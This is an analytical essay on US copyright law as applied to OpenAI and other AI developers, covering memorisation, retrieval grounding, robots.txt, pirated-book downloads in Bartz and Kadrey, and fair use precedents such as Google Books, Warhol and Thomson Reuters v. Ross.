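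According to OpenAI's brief, the publishers' experts in the news cases reported repetition rates between 0.000002 and 0.00011 per cent in real conversations, and the longest verbatim passages they found were 29 and 43 words long. In his own tests, OpenAI's expert submitted prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no repetition in more than 68,000 outputs. When he deliberately tried to extract 19 articles, one from each of the publishers' outlets, he recovered an average of 2.3 per cent of their content using more than 9,400 prompts. The publishers' experts used non-public models and special settings to try to extract more. When they recovered anything, it averaged less than 4.4 per cent of the article.

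All these figures come from a party's brief and measure a product with safeguards. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for verbatim copies, so a low rate in ChatGPT does not show how much text someone could get from the weights without those safeguards. Sag argues that a court should judge outputs "under realistic conditions", which would make the ordinary conversations matter more than the forced extractions. That is a reasonable way to assess what readers receive, but it does not show how much the model has retained.

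The rates for news may also be a poor guide to Wikipedia. More than 95 per cent of the Times articles in the suit predate OpenAI's founding in 2015, and two-thirds predate 1981. Few websites are likely to have reprinted them. Wikipedia's licence allows anyone to republish its articles, and many sites do, so a training set may contain the same paragraph many times. A model is probably more likely, then, to memorise a popular Wikipedia article than an old newspaper story.

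On the first question, recited text is not grounding, because the system supplied no source when it answered. It belongs with training, though the publishers can still complain about the output itself. The answer to the second question could be different, because a reader who gets the opening paragraph of the barn owl article sees the same text whether it came from the weights or from a search. TecStudio's wording could cover both, although the Foundation's stated concern is retrieval.

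A single answer can also combine retrieved text with what the model learned in training. When a system built by Lewis and colleagues generated quiz clues about Ernest Hemingway, it relied on one retrieved passage to begin the title *The Sun Also Rises* and on another to begin *A Farewell to Arms*. After the first word of each title, the passages made little difference. The researchers gave the opening "The Sun" to the same type of language model without any passages, and it completed the title from what it had learned in training. On one set of questions, the full system answered correctly in 11.8 per cent of cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer.

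The model in that experiment was tiny by current standards, with about 400 million weights in its generating part. Still, the experiment shows why the finished text alone may not reveal where its wording came from. If ChatGPT reproduces a sentence about barn owls, the wording could have come from an excerpt in its prompt, its training, or both. The best evidence would be a record of the prompt, but the operator controls that record.

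### How closely answers follow their sources

OpenAI describes Browse as a tool that extracts facts from several pages and combines them in a new response. It says that the excerpts stay hidden and that the model limits how many words an answer can include from any one source. A word limit would prevent ChatGPT from reprinting the barn owl article, but not from paraphrasing it closely and keeping its order, emphasis and details.

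Research on RAG often measures something other than copying. In Lewis and colleagues' study, human judges compared 452 pairs of quiz clues and found the retrieval system's clue more factual in 42.7 per cent of cases and the ordinary model's in 7.1 per cent. This supports the main technical reason for retrieval, that it makes answers more accurate. The comparison did not measure how much of the sources' wording ended up in the clues.

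A researcher would measure that by comparing each answer with the excerpts in its prompt, looking for shared phrases and looser similarities in structure. Outsiders can compare an answer with the pages it links to, but they do not know which excerpts the model received, so they could mistake a memorised phrase for a retrieved one or miss a source that the answer does not link to.

How much an answer takes from its source depends on the question. "When does the museum open?" requires one fact, which almost any answer will state without borrowing much of the source's wording. "Summarise Wikipedia's article on barn owls" will tend to lead the model to follow the whole article. Both answers involve grounding, but only the second is likely to replace a visit for someone who wanted to read the page.

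### Stored pages and later training

A cache is a saved copy that lets software avoid fetching the same page repeatedly. If a chatbot answers from a copy of the barn owl article that it saved last week, the answer is as grounded as it would be with a fresh copy. The saved copy has the same text, except for any corrections made since, but has been kept a week longer.

Retrieval copies can be cached, so a judge can't reliably tell them from training copies by asking whether they are temporary. Lewis and colleagues used a complete copy of Wikipedia that was more than a year old when they published their paper. As a file on a disk, such a copy is indistinguishable from a training dataset. A judge would need to know what the company did with the file when a user asked a question.

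By the same reasoning, an index that only produces links does not involve grounding. OpenAI says that a site that blocks OAI-SearchBot will not appear in ChatGPT's search answers but may still appear as a navigational link. Producing that link requires some copying or recording of information, but the user has to visit the site to read the page.

Retrieved text can also end up in training data. Suppose ChatGPT fetches the barn owl article to answer a question, and OpenAI later trains a new model on the saved page. Grounding the answer in the article and training the model on it need separate treatment, even though both relied on the same download. A company could get a similar result indirectly by training on conversations in which its chatbot had paraphrased the article.

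OpenAI's public documentation only partly explains which of its programs collect training data. The company says that sites can block GPTBot to signal that their content should not be used for training, and it promises not to train its foundation models on data from a fourth program, which checks advertisements. It makes no such explicit promise for OAI-SearchBot or ChatGPT-User. PPC Land reports that in December 2025 OpenAI removed language about training from its description of OAI-SearchBot. Site owners cannot tell from the documentation alone whether OpenAI trains on the pages these two programs fetch.

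Retrieval can also take place within training. Lewis and colleagues gave their model retrieved passages while adjusting its weights, so that it learned to answer correctly with the passages available. The model used source text to generate answers, as in ordinary retrieval, but the researchers used those answers to calculate its error, and the public did not read them. On the Foundation's reasoning, this should count as training, since nobody received a substitute for the article.

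### Pages that users supply, and agents

A user can paste the address of the barn owl article into ChatGPT and ask for a summary. The software opens the page and places its text in the prompt, so this is grounding, even though the user found the page. OpenAI says that robots.txt may not apply because a person asked for the page, much as a person asks a web browser to open one. But a browser displays the page with its credits, licence and links intact, while a chatbot returns a new text based on it.

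Whether that text replaces the original depends on the request. Someone who asks for a summary to avoid reading the article is using the text in its place, unlike someone who has already read the article and wants one term explained. Both requests could involve the same fetched page and the same excerpt.

The grounding test is harder to justify if the user pastes the article's text into the chat. The answer still meets the definition of grounding, because the model bases it on that text. But the operator has not retrieved anything from the web and may have no way of knowing who wrote the text or what licence covers it. Applying the Foundation's rule here would make OpenAI responsible for material its user chose, and nothing in the reports of the brief suggests that the Foundation wants that.

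Agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, complicate the distinction further. An agent asked to plan a birdwatching holiday might search for nesting sites, open thirty pages, take notes, compare train times and book a room. It could read the barn owl article at the second step and use one fact from it at the tenth. The article's wording may pass through several prompts without reaching the user.

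If the agent produces a guide to the local owls, the case resembles ordinary retrieval with more steps. OpenAI says that ChatGPT can consult fifty sources and return a synthesis with links. If the agent only reads a timetable to book the right train, the source text guides an action and the user receives a ticket. By the first question, whether the system supplied source text, both tasks would count as grounding in a broad sense. They would differ on the second question, because a train ticket does not substitute for reading a source.

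## Is copying a page from a website a copyright "use" in itself?

According to Rijo, the Wikimedia Foundation holds that scraping and saving a web page is not yet a "use" that copyright law should judge. American law gives little support to the literal version of this position. It gives much more support to a milder version, in which a court judges the copying together with its later purpose. The two versions would lead to the same result for most scraped pages.

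### Why scraping matters to the Foundation

Many useful services begin by copying web pages without permission. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, saves pages so that people can read them after the originals change or disappear, and Wikipedia's volunteers use those copies to repair dead links in footnotes. The volunteers also catch copyright violations with a tool that fetches web pages and compares their wording with a Wikipedia article. Academic research depends on such copying too. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, an article in the Houston Law Review, traces the use of large datasets containing copyrighted works to university researchers, who found that more varied data made better models.

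If every download needed its own justification, a researcher who gathered a million pages and analysed the 50,000 relevant ones would also have to defend copying the 950,000 she threw away. This concern is reasonable, but the Foundation's rule would protect such projects less than it seems to, because it covers only collecting pages. The Internet Archive also displays its copies, and researchers often publish their datasets. OpenAI, too, put a sample of training data online, and Ziff Davis alleges that hundreds of its articles appear there in full. Stein let a claim based partly on that sample go forward in December 2025.

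The Foundation itself complains that scrapers overload its servers. It found that AI companies' bots caused much of its peak traffic in May and June 2025, and that many of them posed as human readers. According to PYMNTS's *Wikipedia Urges AI Companies to Stop Website Scraping*, the Foundation did not threaten to sue. That is consistent with its position in the brief, under which website owners, including the Foundation, would have no copyright claim over the copying alone.

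### What the Copyright Act covers

Section 106 of the Copyright Act gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to reproduce it in copies. Anyone who makes a copy without permission infringes that right unless an exception applies, even if nobody reads the copy. A web page saved on a company's disk is a copy in this sense.

In the Authors Guild memorandum, the class plaintiffs base their claim over the LibGen downloads on this right. OpenAI tried in July 2025 to have claims over downloaded training data removed from the plaintiffs' complaint, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks to Toss Claims it Says Broadened Merged AI Suits* (2025). The plaintiffs' September 2026 motion still includes the downloads.

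The word "use" comes from section 107, the fair use provision, which covers "use by reproduction in copies". Under that wording, making a copy is one way of using a work. Congress also wrote exceptions for some copies that libraries make and for temporary recordings by broadcasters. Neither exception would have much point if copying alone were never a use.

The Foundation could reply that the first fair use factor concerns the purpose of a use, and that a download has no purpose apart from what the copier plans to do with it. This is a good reason to judge the download and the later act together, but it doesn't show that the download was not a use.

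### "No use" and "excused use"

Suppose a company scrapes 1,000 newspaper articles, trains a model on 600 of them and leaves the other 400 in storage.

If scraping is not a use, the newspaper can complain only about the training on the 600 copies. If scraping is a use that a later purpose can excuse, the company has the burden of proving that all 1,000 copies were justified. Fair use in training would justify the 600 copies used for it. For the other 400, the company would have to show that collecting more than it needed was a reasonable part of preparing to train. If a court judges each download by itself, the later training can't excuse any of them.

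The difference also matters when a company uses one copy twice, as OpenAI may do when it crawls a page for both training and search. A court that judged the download by its later purpose could find the same download fair for training and unfair for retrieval. If the download is not a use, the court can rule on only the training and the retrieval. This is probably the best practical argument for the Foundation's position, because a ruling against retrieval would then not make the original download unlawful too.

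A court can reach the same result without denying that copying is a use. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court said that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. Stein could therefore excuse OpenAI for saving a page to train on and still hold it liable for putting the page's text into answers.

### Copies made along the way

In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a federal appeals court considered an argument much like the Foundation's. Accolade wanted its video games to run on Sega's Genesis console. Its engineers bought Sega's game cartridges, copied the programs in full and translated the code into readable form to learn how the games worked with the console. Accolade then wrote its own games. Sega sued over the copies made during this work, which lawyers call intermediate copies.

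Accolade argued that intermediate copies could not infringe if the finished games did not contain Sega's protected material. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, rejected this argument because the Copyright Act makes no exception for such copies. It then held that the copying was fair use because Accolade had a legitimate reason to study the code and no other way to reach the functional parts, which copyright does not protect.

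*Sega* thus supports OpenAI's argument about a fair purpose but not the Foundation's argument that no use took place. Sag cites it among the cases that favour training. The Copyright Alliance says the reverse engineering cases differ from this one. One difference is that Accolade had bought its cartridges, so the decision is little help on pirated books. It also comes from another circuit, so Stein need not follow it.

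*Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008) binds the district judge because the Second Circuit decided it. The cable company Cablevision offered a video recorder that stored programmes on the company's servers instead of in a box at the customer's home. To run it, Cablevision passed its channels through temporary memory, where no piece of a programme stayed for more than 1.2 seconds. The court held that Cablevision had not made copies there, because the Copyright Act requires a copy to last for more than a "transitory duration".

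This is the closest American law comes to saying that some copying does not count under copyright. It might cover text that passes briefly through the chips that train a model. But it can't cover a saved page or a dataset that a company keeps for years, which is what the news plaintiffs are complaining about. It is less clear whether it covers pages fetched for a chatbot's answer, because some are kept longer than others and the court did not say how brief a copy must be.

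The court also held that the customer who pressed "record", rather than Cablevision, made the lasting recordings. OpenAI could similarly argue that the user, rather than OpenAI, copies a page that ChatGPT opens at the user's request. The argument would be weaker, though, because Cablevision's customers picked the programme, while ChatGPT's software usually picks the pages. The Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *American Broadcasting v. Aereo* undercut what the Second Circuit said in Cablevision about public performance, but not what it said about short-lived copies.

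### Pirated books in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

Within days of each other in June 2025, two judges in northern California considered downloads from pirate libraries. Both found training on books transformative, but they treated the downloading differently.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup considered the acquisition of books separately from the training. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and kept them in a permanent library, whether or not it trained on them. Alsup held that building this library was a separate use and was not fair. He also wrote that downloading available books from a pirate site is "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the copier immediately uses them for a transformative purpose and then discards them.

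The class plaintiffs quote that sentence prominently, but Alsup went on to say he did not need to decide the case on that rule, because Anthropic had not used the books only for training. The broad statement is therefore his opinion rather than the basis of his ruling. No appeals court reviewed it before Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria considered the downloads in light of their purpose. He found that training was transformative, and reasoned that downloading books for training was therefore transformative too. He still treated the source as relevant, and it might have counted against Meta if, for example, the downloads had helped keep the pirate libraries going. He also left open a claim that Meta had distributed parts of books to other people while downloading them, using file-sharing software that can upload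 and download at the same time.

The two rulings are closer than they appear. Alsup ruled against a company that kept pirated books for purposes other than training, and Chhabria ruled for one that he found had downloaded them only for training. The class plaintiffs use this difference to distinguish their case from *Kadrey*, saying that OpenAI used the books it downloaded for several other purposes. The public version of their motion redacts the details. If they can prove those other uses, they could win on some of the downloads under either judge's approach. Otherwise, Stein will have to choose between the two.

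The plaintiffs argue that *Warhol* settles this question because it requires a court to judge each use separately. But the use in *Warhol* was the licensing of a portrait to a magazine, and the Supreme Court expressed no opinion on whether Warhol had been entitled to make the portrait. The decision separates uses that have different purposes, which does not clearly separate a download from the training it was made for.

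*American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1994 Second Circuit decision, helps the authors more. A Texaco scientist photocopied whole journal articles for his files, and the company argued that the copies served research. The court held that this was not fair use. It added that a newspaper could not photocopy books on journalism for its reporters just because it reports news. Stein would have to weigh that decision against the same court's later approval of Google's book scanning, where a new purpose excused copying whole books, though Google scanned books that libraries already owned.

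The plaintiffs also quote Stein's own earlier opinions, including *Byrne v. BBC* (2001), where he observed that someone who makes an unauthorised copy no longer needs to buy one. This reasoning applies much less well to a free web page than to a book OpenAI could have bought, because the publisher sends the page to anyone who requests it and nobody avoids a purchase by saving it. Even if Stein follows Alsup on LibGen, he could therefore treat ordinary scraping more leniently.

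The federal government's support for OpenAI may not help with LibGen either. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, the administration asked Stein to treat how material was acquired as a separate issue from training. The law firm contrasts this with an earlier report in which the US Copyright Office treated the source of the material as central to deciding whether training was fair.

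### Sag's alternative

Sag would count OpenAI's "unsavory sources" under market harm instead of judging the downloads separately. A court would then ask what the copyright owners lost because OpenAI did not get the works lawfully. For a book on sale, the direct loss is at least the price of a copy. At $20 each, the 194 books in the authors' motion would cost $3,880. The court would also have to consider the effect if every AI company did the same, but even a hundred companies would owe only $388,000. If the downloading is a separate infringement, the authors can instead claim statutory damages of $750 to $150,000 per work. For 194 books that comes to between $145,500 and $29.1 million, and a certified class could include far more books.

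Sag's approach sensibly treats a pirated novel, which replaces a sale, differently from a scraped encyclopedia article, which doesn't. But a judge who found training highly transformative would probably give that more weight than the lost price of one copy, so piracy would cost an AI company almost nothing.

The Second Circuit has also considered a bad source at a different point in the analysis, under the first fair use factor. In *NXIVM v. Ross Institute* (2004), which the Copyright Alliance cites, critics of a self-improvement company quoted its confidential course manual. They got it from a participant who had promised not to share it. The court counted this against the critics but still thought their use was probably fair. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court doubted that bad faith should matter at all. *NXIVM* gives Stein a precedent for treating the source as one consideration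 among several, which is closer to Sag's view than to the authors'.

### Ignoring robots.txt

A company can also break the law by how it accesses a page. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a protected work. This violation is separate from copyright infringement and from the news plaintiffs' claim about stripped copyright notices.

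Ziff Davis sued under section 1201, alleging that OpenAI's crawler took pages that Ziff Davis had marked off-limits to it in robots.txt files. OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss Ziff Davis Complaint* (2025) argued that such a file does not control access and that ignoring it is not circumvention. In *Opinion & Order*, Stein (2025) agreed on both points on 15 December. He compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not prevent anyone from walking on the lawn.

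Ziff Davis then tried to add a more serious allegation to its complaint. It said that OpenAI had encouraged website owners to rely on robots.txt, found that obeying it hindered OpenAI's own work, and then reconfigured its crawler to bypass it. Stein refused the addition in a second *Opinion & Order* (2025), dated 18 December. He reasoned that even if the allegation was true, robots.txt works only on a crawler whose owner has chosen to obey it.

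That reading fits the statute, but it settles little about scraping. The law professor Eric Goldman points out in his blog post *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* that the December 15 ruling addresses only section 1201. A publisher might still sue under state law, for instance for breach of a website's terms, but federal copyright law overrides state claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim for that reason in the same ruling.

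Robots.txt files may matter more to OpenAI's own defence. OpenAI says that publishers who did not disallow its crawler gave an implied licence for Browse. It can consistently argue that robots.txt expresses a publisher's wishes without enforcing them, and that a publisher who expresses no objection consents. But on that reasoning, a publisher that did disallow the crawler refused consent, and OpenAI would need fair use to excuse what it copied from that publisher's site.

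### Bypassing a paywall

A paywall that sends an article only to readers who enter a subscriber's password controls access in the way section 1201 describes. Stein's robots.txt rulings do not decide the question for paywalls, and Ziff Davis mostly does not use them. Some newspapers have much looser paywalls. Their sites may send the whole article to the browser and cover it with a subscription notice, or count a reader's free articles with a file that the reader can delete. A crawler that only reads the text it receives might not circumvent anything.

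The question came up again when the court unsealed evidence in September 2026. In *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*, an article drafted with AI and edited by her, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports that the filings raise questions about paywalled material. She cites Alan Chapell, a technology consultant, who said that evidence of deliberate circumvention would be a more serious problem for OpenAI. The article describes no specific instance of OpenAI getting past a paywall and does not report OpenAI's answer on the point.

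According to Abu-Fadel, Chapell used the word "eviscerates" about an OpenAI executive's admission that the company's products substitute for publishers' work, which concerns market harm. The headline of the report by Davies and Guaglione (2026), *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*, instead applies the word to a paywall violation. In another unsealed remark, a Microsoft executive called OpenAI's web scraping the "largest theft of labor in human history" (Dent, 2026, *Microsoft executive called OpenAI's web scraping the 'largest theft of labor'*). That remark may help the publishers argue that any infringement was wilful, which would raise the possible damages, but it is not evidence that anyone bypassed a paywall.

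If such evidence emerges, a fair use ruling might not protect OpenAI from a circumvention claim. The Second Circuit explained in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) that the ban on circumvention concerns how someone gets past the barrier, not what they do with the work afterwards. OpenAI could therefore win on training and still be liable for how it reached some of the articles, if a publisher brought and proved that claim.

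## Is training on copied pages fair use?

Two federal judges in California ruled in 2025 that training language models on copyrighted books was fair use, and the Wikimedia Foundation thinks Judge Stein should probably reach the same result for ChatGPT. But in September 2026, an appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against a company that had trained a legal search engine on a competitor's material. None of these rulings binds Stein, and the two California judges disagreed about what counts as harm to an author's market.

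The Foundation reportedly argues that training is fair use where the resulting model differs from the works it was trained on. Developers would then not need to follow the works' licences, because fair use requires no permission. CC BY-SA 4.0 expressly exempts uses that the law already allows. Developers could therefore keep training on copied pages, as Rijo notes, and would not have to credit Wikipedia's volunteers for it.

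That wording leaves open what a court should examine. A file of weights never looks like an encyclopedia article, so every model would pass if a court compared only those two things. The condition could rule out some models only if the court also considered what a model does. A model that regularly reproduced its training text would then fail, and one that its developer built to compete with the works it was trained on might fail too. The class plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of building that second kind of model. The Foundation's hedged conclusion also covers only the models behind ChatGPT.

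### Three precedents that bind Judge Stein

Both sides rely heavily on three decisions of the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit.

In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), known as *Google Books*, the Second Circuit approved Google's scanning of millions of library books for a search tool. Anyone could search the full text, but Google displayed only a few three-line snippets per search. The authors' experts recovered up to 16 per cent of a book by combining many snippets. The court accepted that Google would cost authors some sales, for instance when a reader needed only a date that appeared in a snippet. But it reasoned that copyright does not protect facts and that scattered snippets were no real substitute for a book. OpenAI concludes that a company may copy whole works for a new purpose if the public sees little of their text. The authors suing OpenAI reply that Google helped readers find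 books and did not use the prose in them to produce new ones.

*Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) made it harder to defend a copy as fair use by claiming that it has a new meaning. Andy Warhol based a set of silkscreen portraits of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. After Prince died in 2016, the Warhol Foundation licensed one of the portraits to a magazine for $10,000. The Supreme Court held that the first fair use factor favoured Goldsmith, because she too licensed pictures of Prince to magazines. Warhol's portrait looked different and arguably made a point about fame, but the magazine used it for the same purpose. The Copyright Alliance argues that this decision significantly undermines the older cases OpenAI cites. OpenAI says it passes the test easily, because its purpose could hardly be further from a novelist's.

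In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the case about a company scientist who photocopied journal articles, the Second Circuit counted the licence fees that Texaco had not paid as market harm. Publishers already sold photocopying licences through the Copyright Clearance Center. The court limited this kind of harm to licensing markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". According to the *Class Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law* (2026), signed by the authors' lead lawyer, Justin Nelson, the Copyright Clearance Center now offers licences for AI.

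### Learning language or replacing writers

OpenAI's best evidence that it wanted only the patterns of language is that its engineers measure progress during training by regularly testing the model on text they have kept out of the training data. A model that had merely memorised its books would do badly on such a test, so the testing is good evidence that OpenAI was not trying to build a model that reproduces books. It is weaker evidence against the authors' main complaint, because a model that has learned to write a new thriller would also do well.

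The federal government fully supports OpenAI on this point. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (1 September 2026) calls training on written works "exceedingly transformative" and says that OpenAI's commercial motive does not change this. The department wants the court to examine training separately from outputs. In its view, a chatbot's reconstruction of an article might infringe, but the training would still be fair. The statement covers only training, so it does not directly help OpenAI on Browse. The Foundation needs the same separation between uses to approve training and condemn retrieval.

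But the department applies the separation unevenly. It refuses to count competition from a model's outputs as harm caused by training, yet it counts the stories, songs and scientific advances that people produce with those outputs as benefits of training. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court allowed judges to weigh public benefits, but a judge who credits training with the benefits of outputs should probably also consider the harm they cause.

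Sag is more consistent, since he would look at a model's outputs in ordinary use when deciding whether the training was transformative. He expects OpenAI to pass that test. He says courts have for two decades allowed technical copying that does not deliver an author's expression to a new audience, unless it significantly harms the market. His examples include book search and plagiarism detection.

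The class plaintiffs respond with evidence of what OpenAI intended. They quote employees who called the models "very very good at writing stories" and expected them to cause "economic disruption." They also say that OpenAI's head of writing quality repeatedly said he intended the models to substitute for authors in the case. The public version redacts most of the supporting documents. The plaintiffs say the California judges found training transformative partly because they had seen no such evidence. Judge Alsup wrote in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that Anthropic had not trained its models to supplant the books, and Judge Chhabria left open in *Kadrey v. Meta* the possibility of a different result if a company designed its model to write competing works.

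This is the authors' best argument on the first factor, but it may not be enough for a ruling without a trial. More than a billion people use OpenAI's models, presumably most of them for things other than writing novels, and one manager's ambition may not be why the company copied a particular book years earlier.

The plaintiffs also argue that OpenAI did not need their books. Under *Warhol*, a copier must justify the copying, particularly where the copy might replace the original. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI and Microsoft have admitted they could build a useful general model, one that recommends a nearby park or writes computer code, without training on *A Game of Thrones*. They cite Stein's own opinion in *Byrne v. BBC*, about a song the BBC recorded for a broadcast on Irish politics. He wrote that the BBC would lose on the first factor if equally informative, non-infringing alternatives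 existed.

Google could answer this kind of objection simply, because nobody can search a book that Google has not scanned. OpenAI must rely on something closer to Alsup's reasoning, that if a developer reasonably needs a vast number of works, using any one of them is about as reasonable as using another. Otherwise every author could say that the model would have worked without their book, and the developer could not justify using any of them. The plaintiffs reply that OpenAI could need a great deal of text without needing copyrighted books. Whether it needed them depends on how good a model it could have built from free and licensed text, and most of the evidence on that is redacted in the public version of the plaintiffs' brief.

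### What OpenAI copied, and how much

The second factor, the nature of the work, appears to favour the authors. In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), the Second Circuit ruled against a digital library that lent out scanned books without a licence, and placed both fiction and nonfiction close to the core of what copyright protects. OpenAI answers that it sought the parts of a book that nobody owns, such as facts, idioms and grammatical patterns. OpenAI and the government both say this factor rarely decides a case.

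On the third factor, the amount copied, the government and OpenAI both rely on the discussion in *Google Books* of how much text reaches the public. OpenAI compares the 16 per cent recovered in that case with the 0.6 per cent of *A Game of Thrones* that the authors' expert extracted. The comparison slightly favours OpenAI, because the 0.6 per cent is a single unbroken passage and the 16 per cent combined many snippets. But Google displayed its snippets on purpose, whereas OpenAI's models are not designed to display any of the text. Alsup and Chhabria both thought it reasonable to train on whole books.

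### The rulings on AI training so far

Alsup called Anthropic's training "spectacularly" transformative. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* had not claimed that Anthropic's chatbot gave its users infringing copies, so he did not have to decide what such copies would mean for training. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement concerned the pirated books. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the settlement received approval in July 2026, so an appeals court is unlikely to review what Alsup said about training.

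Chhabria also ruled for the AI company, but he said the plaintiffs lost because they made the wrong arguments. He thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would be unlawful in most cases because the models could flood the market with competing works, a point the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had barely raised. He did not need this view to decide the case, so it is dicta, which other courts are free to ignore.

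In his brief of 29 October 2026, Sag still counted only these two rulings on training language models with books. Two other California cases raise similar issues. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, music publishers are suing over song lyrics, and in *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, authors are suing the software company Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML over books. Neither Sag nor the Copyright Alliance cites a ruling from either case. A fair use decision would have helped either Sag or the Alliance, so there probably was none by the end of October.

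The first appeals court to rule on AI training considered a different kind of system. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the start-up Ross wanted to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judge's opinion. Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from judges' opinions, graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant answers. The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross's software learned from these memos to match questions with passages, and it showed users only the judges' own words.

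The Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that copyright protected the headnotes and that Ross's use was not fair, because Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose and aspired to compete directly. Ross's advertisements compared it with Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reports that Ross conceded at the June hearing that "at some level" the two products were the same to a user.

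The decision is awkward for OpenAI because Ross lost even though it never showed the public any of the text it had copied, so hiding the copies does not always make training fair. It is also awkward for the Foundation's argument as reported, because Ross's search engine was nothing like a headnote, and Ross would have won if the only test were whether the model differs from the works. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, takes the ruling to depend on the model's purpose, and the Foundation's condition makes more sense if "differs" means that the model serves a different purpose.

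But the two cases differ considerably. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed out before the hearing that Ross's system did not generate text, that headnotes involve relatively little creativity, and that Ross competed with Westlaw more directly than chatbots compete with the works in the other suits. The first and third differences help OpenAI, but the second helps the novelists, since Thomson Reuters won with material that copyright protects less strongly than fiction.

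In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) wrote for the Copyright Alliance that the ruling should concern companies such as OpenAI. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of fair use and of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Mills goes too far in reporting that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging, because Montgomery-Reeves's own summary of the holding rests on competition and a similar purpose.

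Ross had also pointed the court to the government's statement in the OpenAI case. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The statement is about large language models, so Ross's defeat does not mean the Third Circuit disagreed with the government about ChatGPT.

### Lost licence fees

The authors say OpenAI deprived them of fees that AI companies now pay to others. They count more than 120 publicly disclosed licences between content owners and AI companies, and put the industry's payments for books at well over $1 billion. That total includes compensation for past use, so the Anthropic settlement may account for most of it. The Copyright Alliance cites deals such as the one between The New York Times and Amazon.

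OpenAI calls the argument circular. If a novelist says she lost a $2,500 fee when a developer trained on her book, she is assuming the developer needed her permission. The developer needed permission only if the training was not fair use, which is what the court has to decide. If lost fees of this kind always counted against fair use, any copyright owner could defeat it by naming a price.

The authors can reply with *Texaco*, where the Second Circuit avoided circular reasoning by counting only fees from markets that already existed or were likely to develop. A working market is evidence that buyers and sellers can agree on terms, and a ruling that made payment unnecessary would cost some writers income.

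But the same court limited this reply in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a case about a publisher that reproduced concert posters at a small size in a history of the Grateful Dead. It held that an owner cannot claim lost fees from a transformative use, even if other people have paid for similar uses. *Texaco* therefore helps the authors only if training is not transformative. Alsup and Chhabria both found that it is, and both refused to count the fees.

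The two sides also disagree about whether anyone could license enough training data. Sag says it is impossible at the scale of the internet, and that in existing deals developers are often paying for access or to avoid a lawsuit. Rough arithmetic supports him on ordinary web pages. If a developer split $1 billion across a dataset of 10 trillion tokens in proportion to length, the 4,000-token article on barn owls would earn 40 cents, less than the cost of finding out whom to pay. *A Game of Thrones*, at roughly 400,000 tokens, would earn about $40. Good prose would surely command a higher price than the average web page, but developers would still face the cost of making millions of separate agreements. The objection is much weaker for the Times, which could license more than six million articles in one contract.

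The Department of Justice fears that only the largest technology companies could afford licensing fees, which it describes as a subsidy for old mainstream media companies. It takes no position on whether a general licensing system is feasible. It also notes that even if training is fair use, publishers can sell AI companies access to paywalled or real-time material. A win for OpenAI would therefore not end licensing, though publishers would have less to sell.

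### Market dilution

The authors' dilution theory is that machine-written books can take sales from their books without copying them. It draws heavily on Chhabria's opinion in *Kadrey*. He reasoned that a reader who buys a machine-written romance instead of a human-written one has still substituted one for the other. Copyright exists to encourage people to write, and he thought an endless supply of cheap competing books could severely discourage them. The US Copyright Office appeared to endorse a similar theory in a May 2025 report.

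Alsup rejected the idea in *Bartz*, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. OpenAI likewise argues that copyright protects an author's expression and not her share of the market. It cites *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), in which the Supreme Court said that a parody may destroy demand for the original without causing any harm that copyright law recognises.

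The government's lawyers also cite Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. They say that on Chhabria's reasoning, she would have owed Hemingway money every time she published something. The comparison misses Chhabria's point about quantity and speed, since Didion could never have written enough to displace Hemingway's books from the market. The class plaintiffs answer Alsup's comparison to schoolchildren in the same way, arguing that a child does not produce unlimited text at almost no cost.

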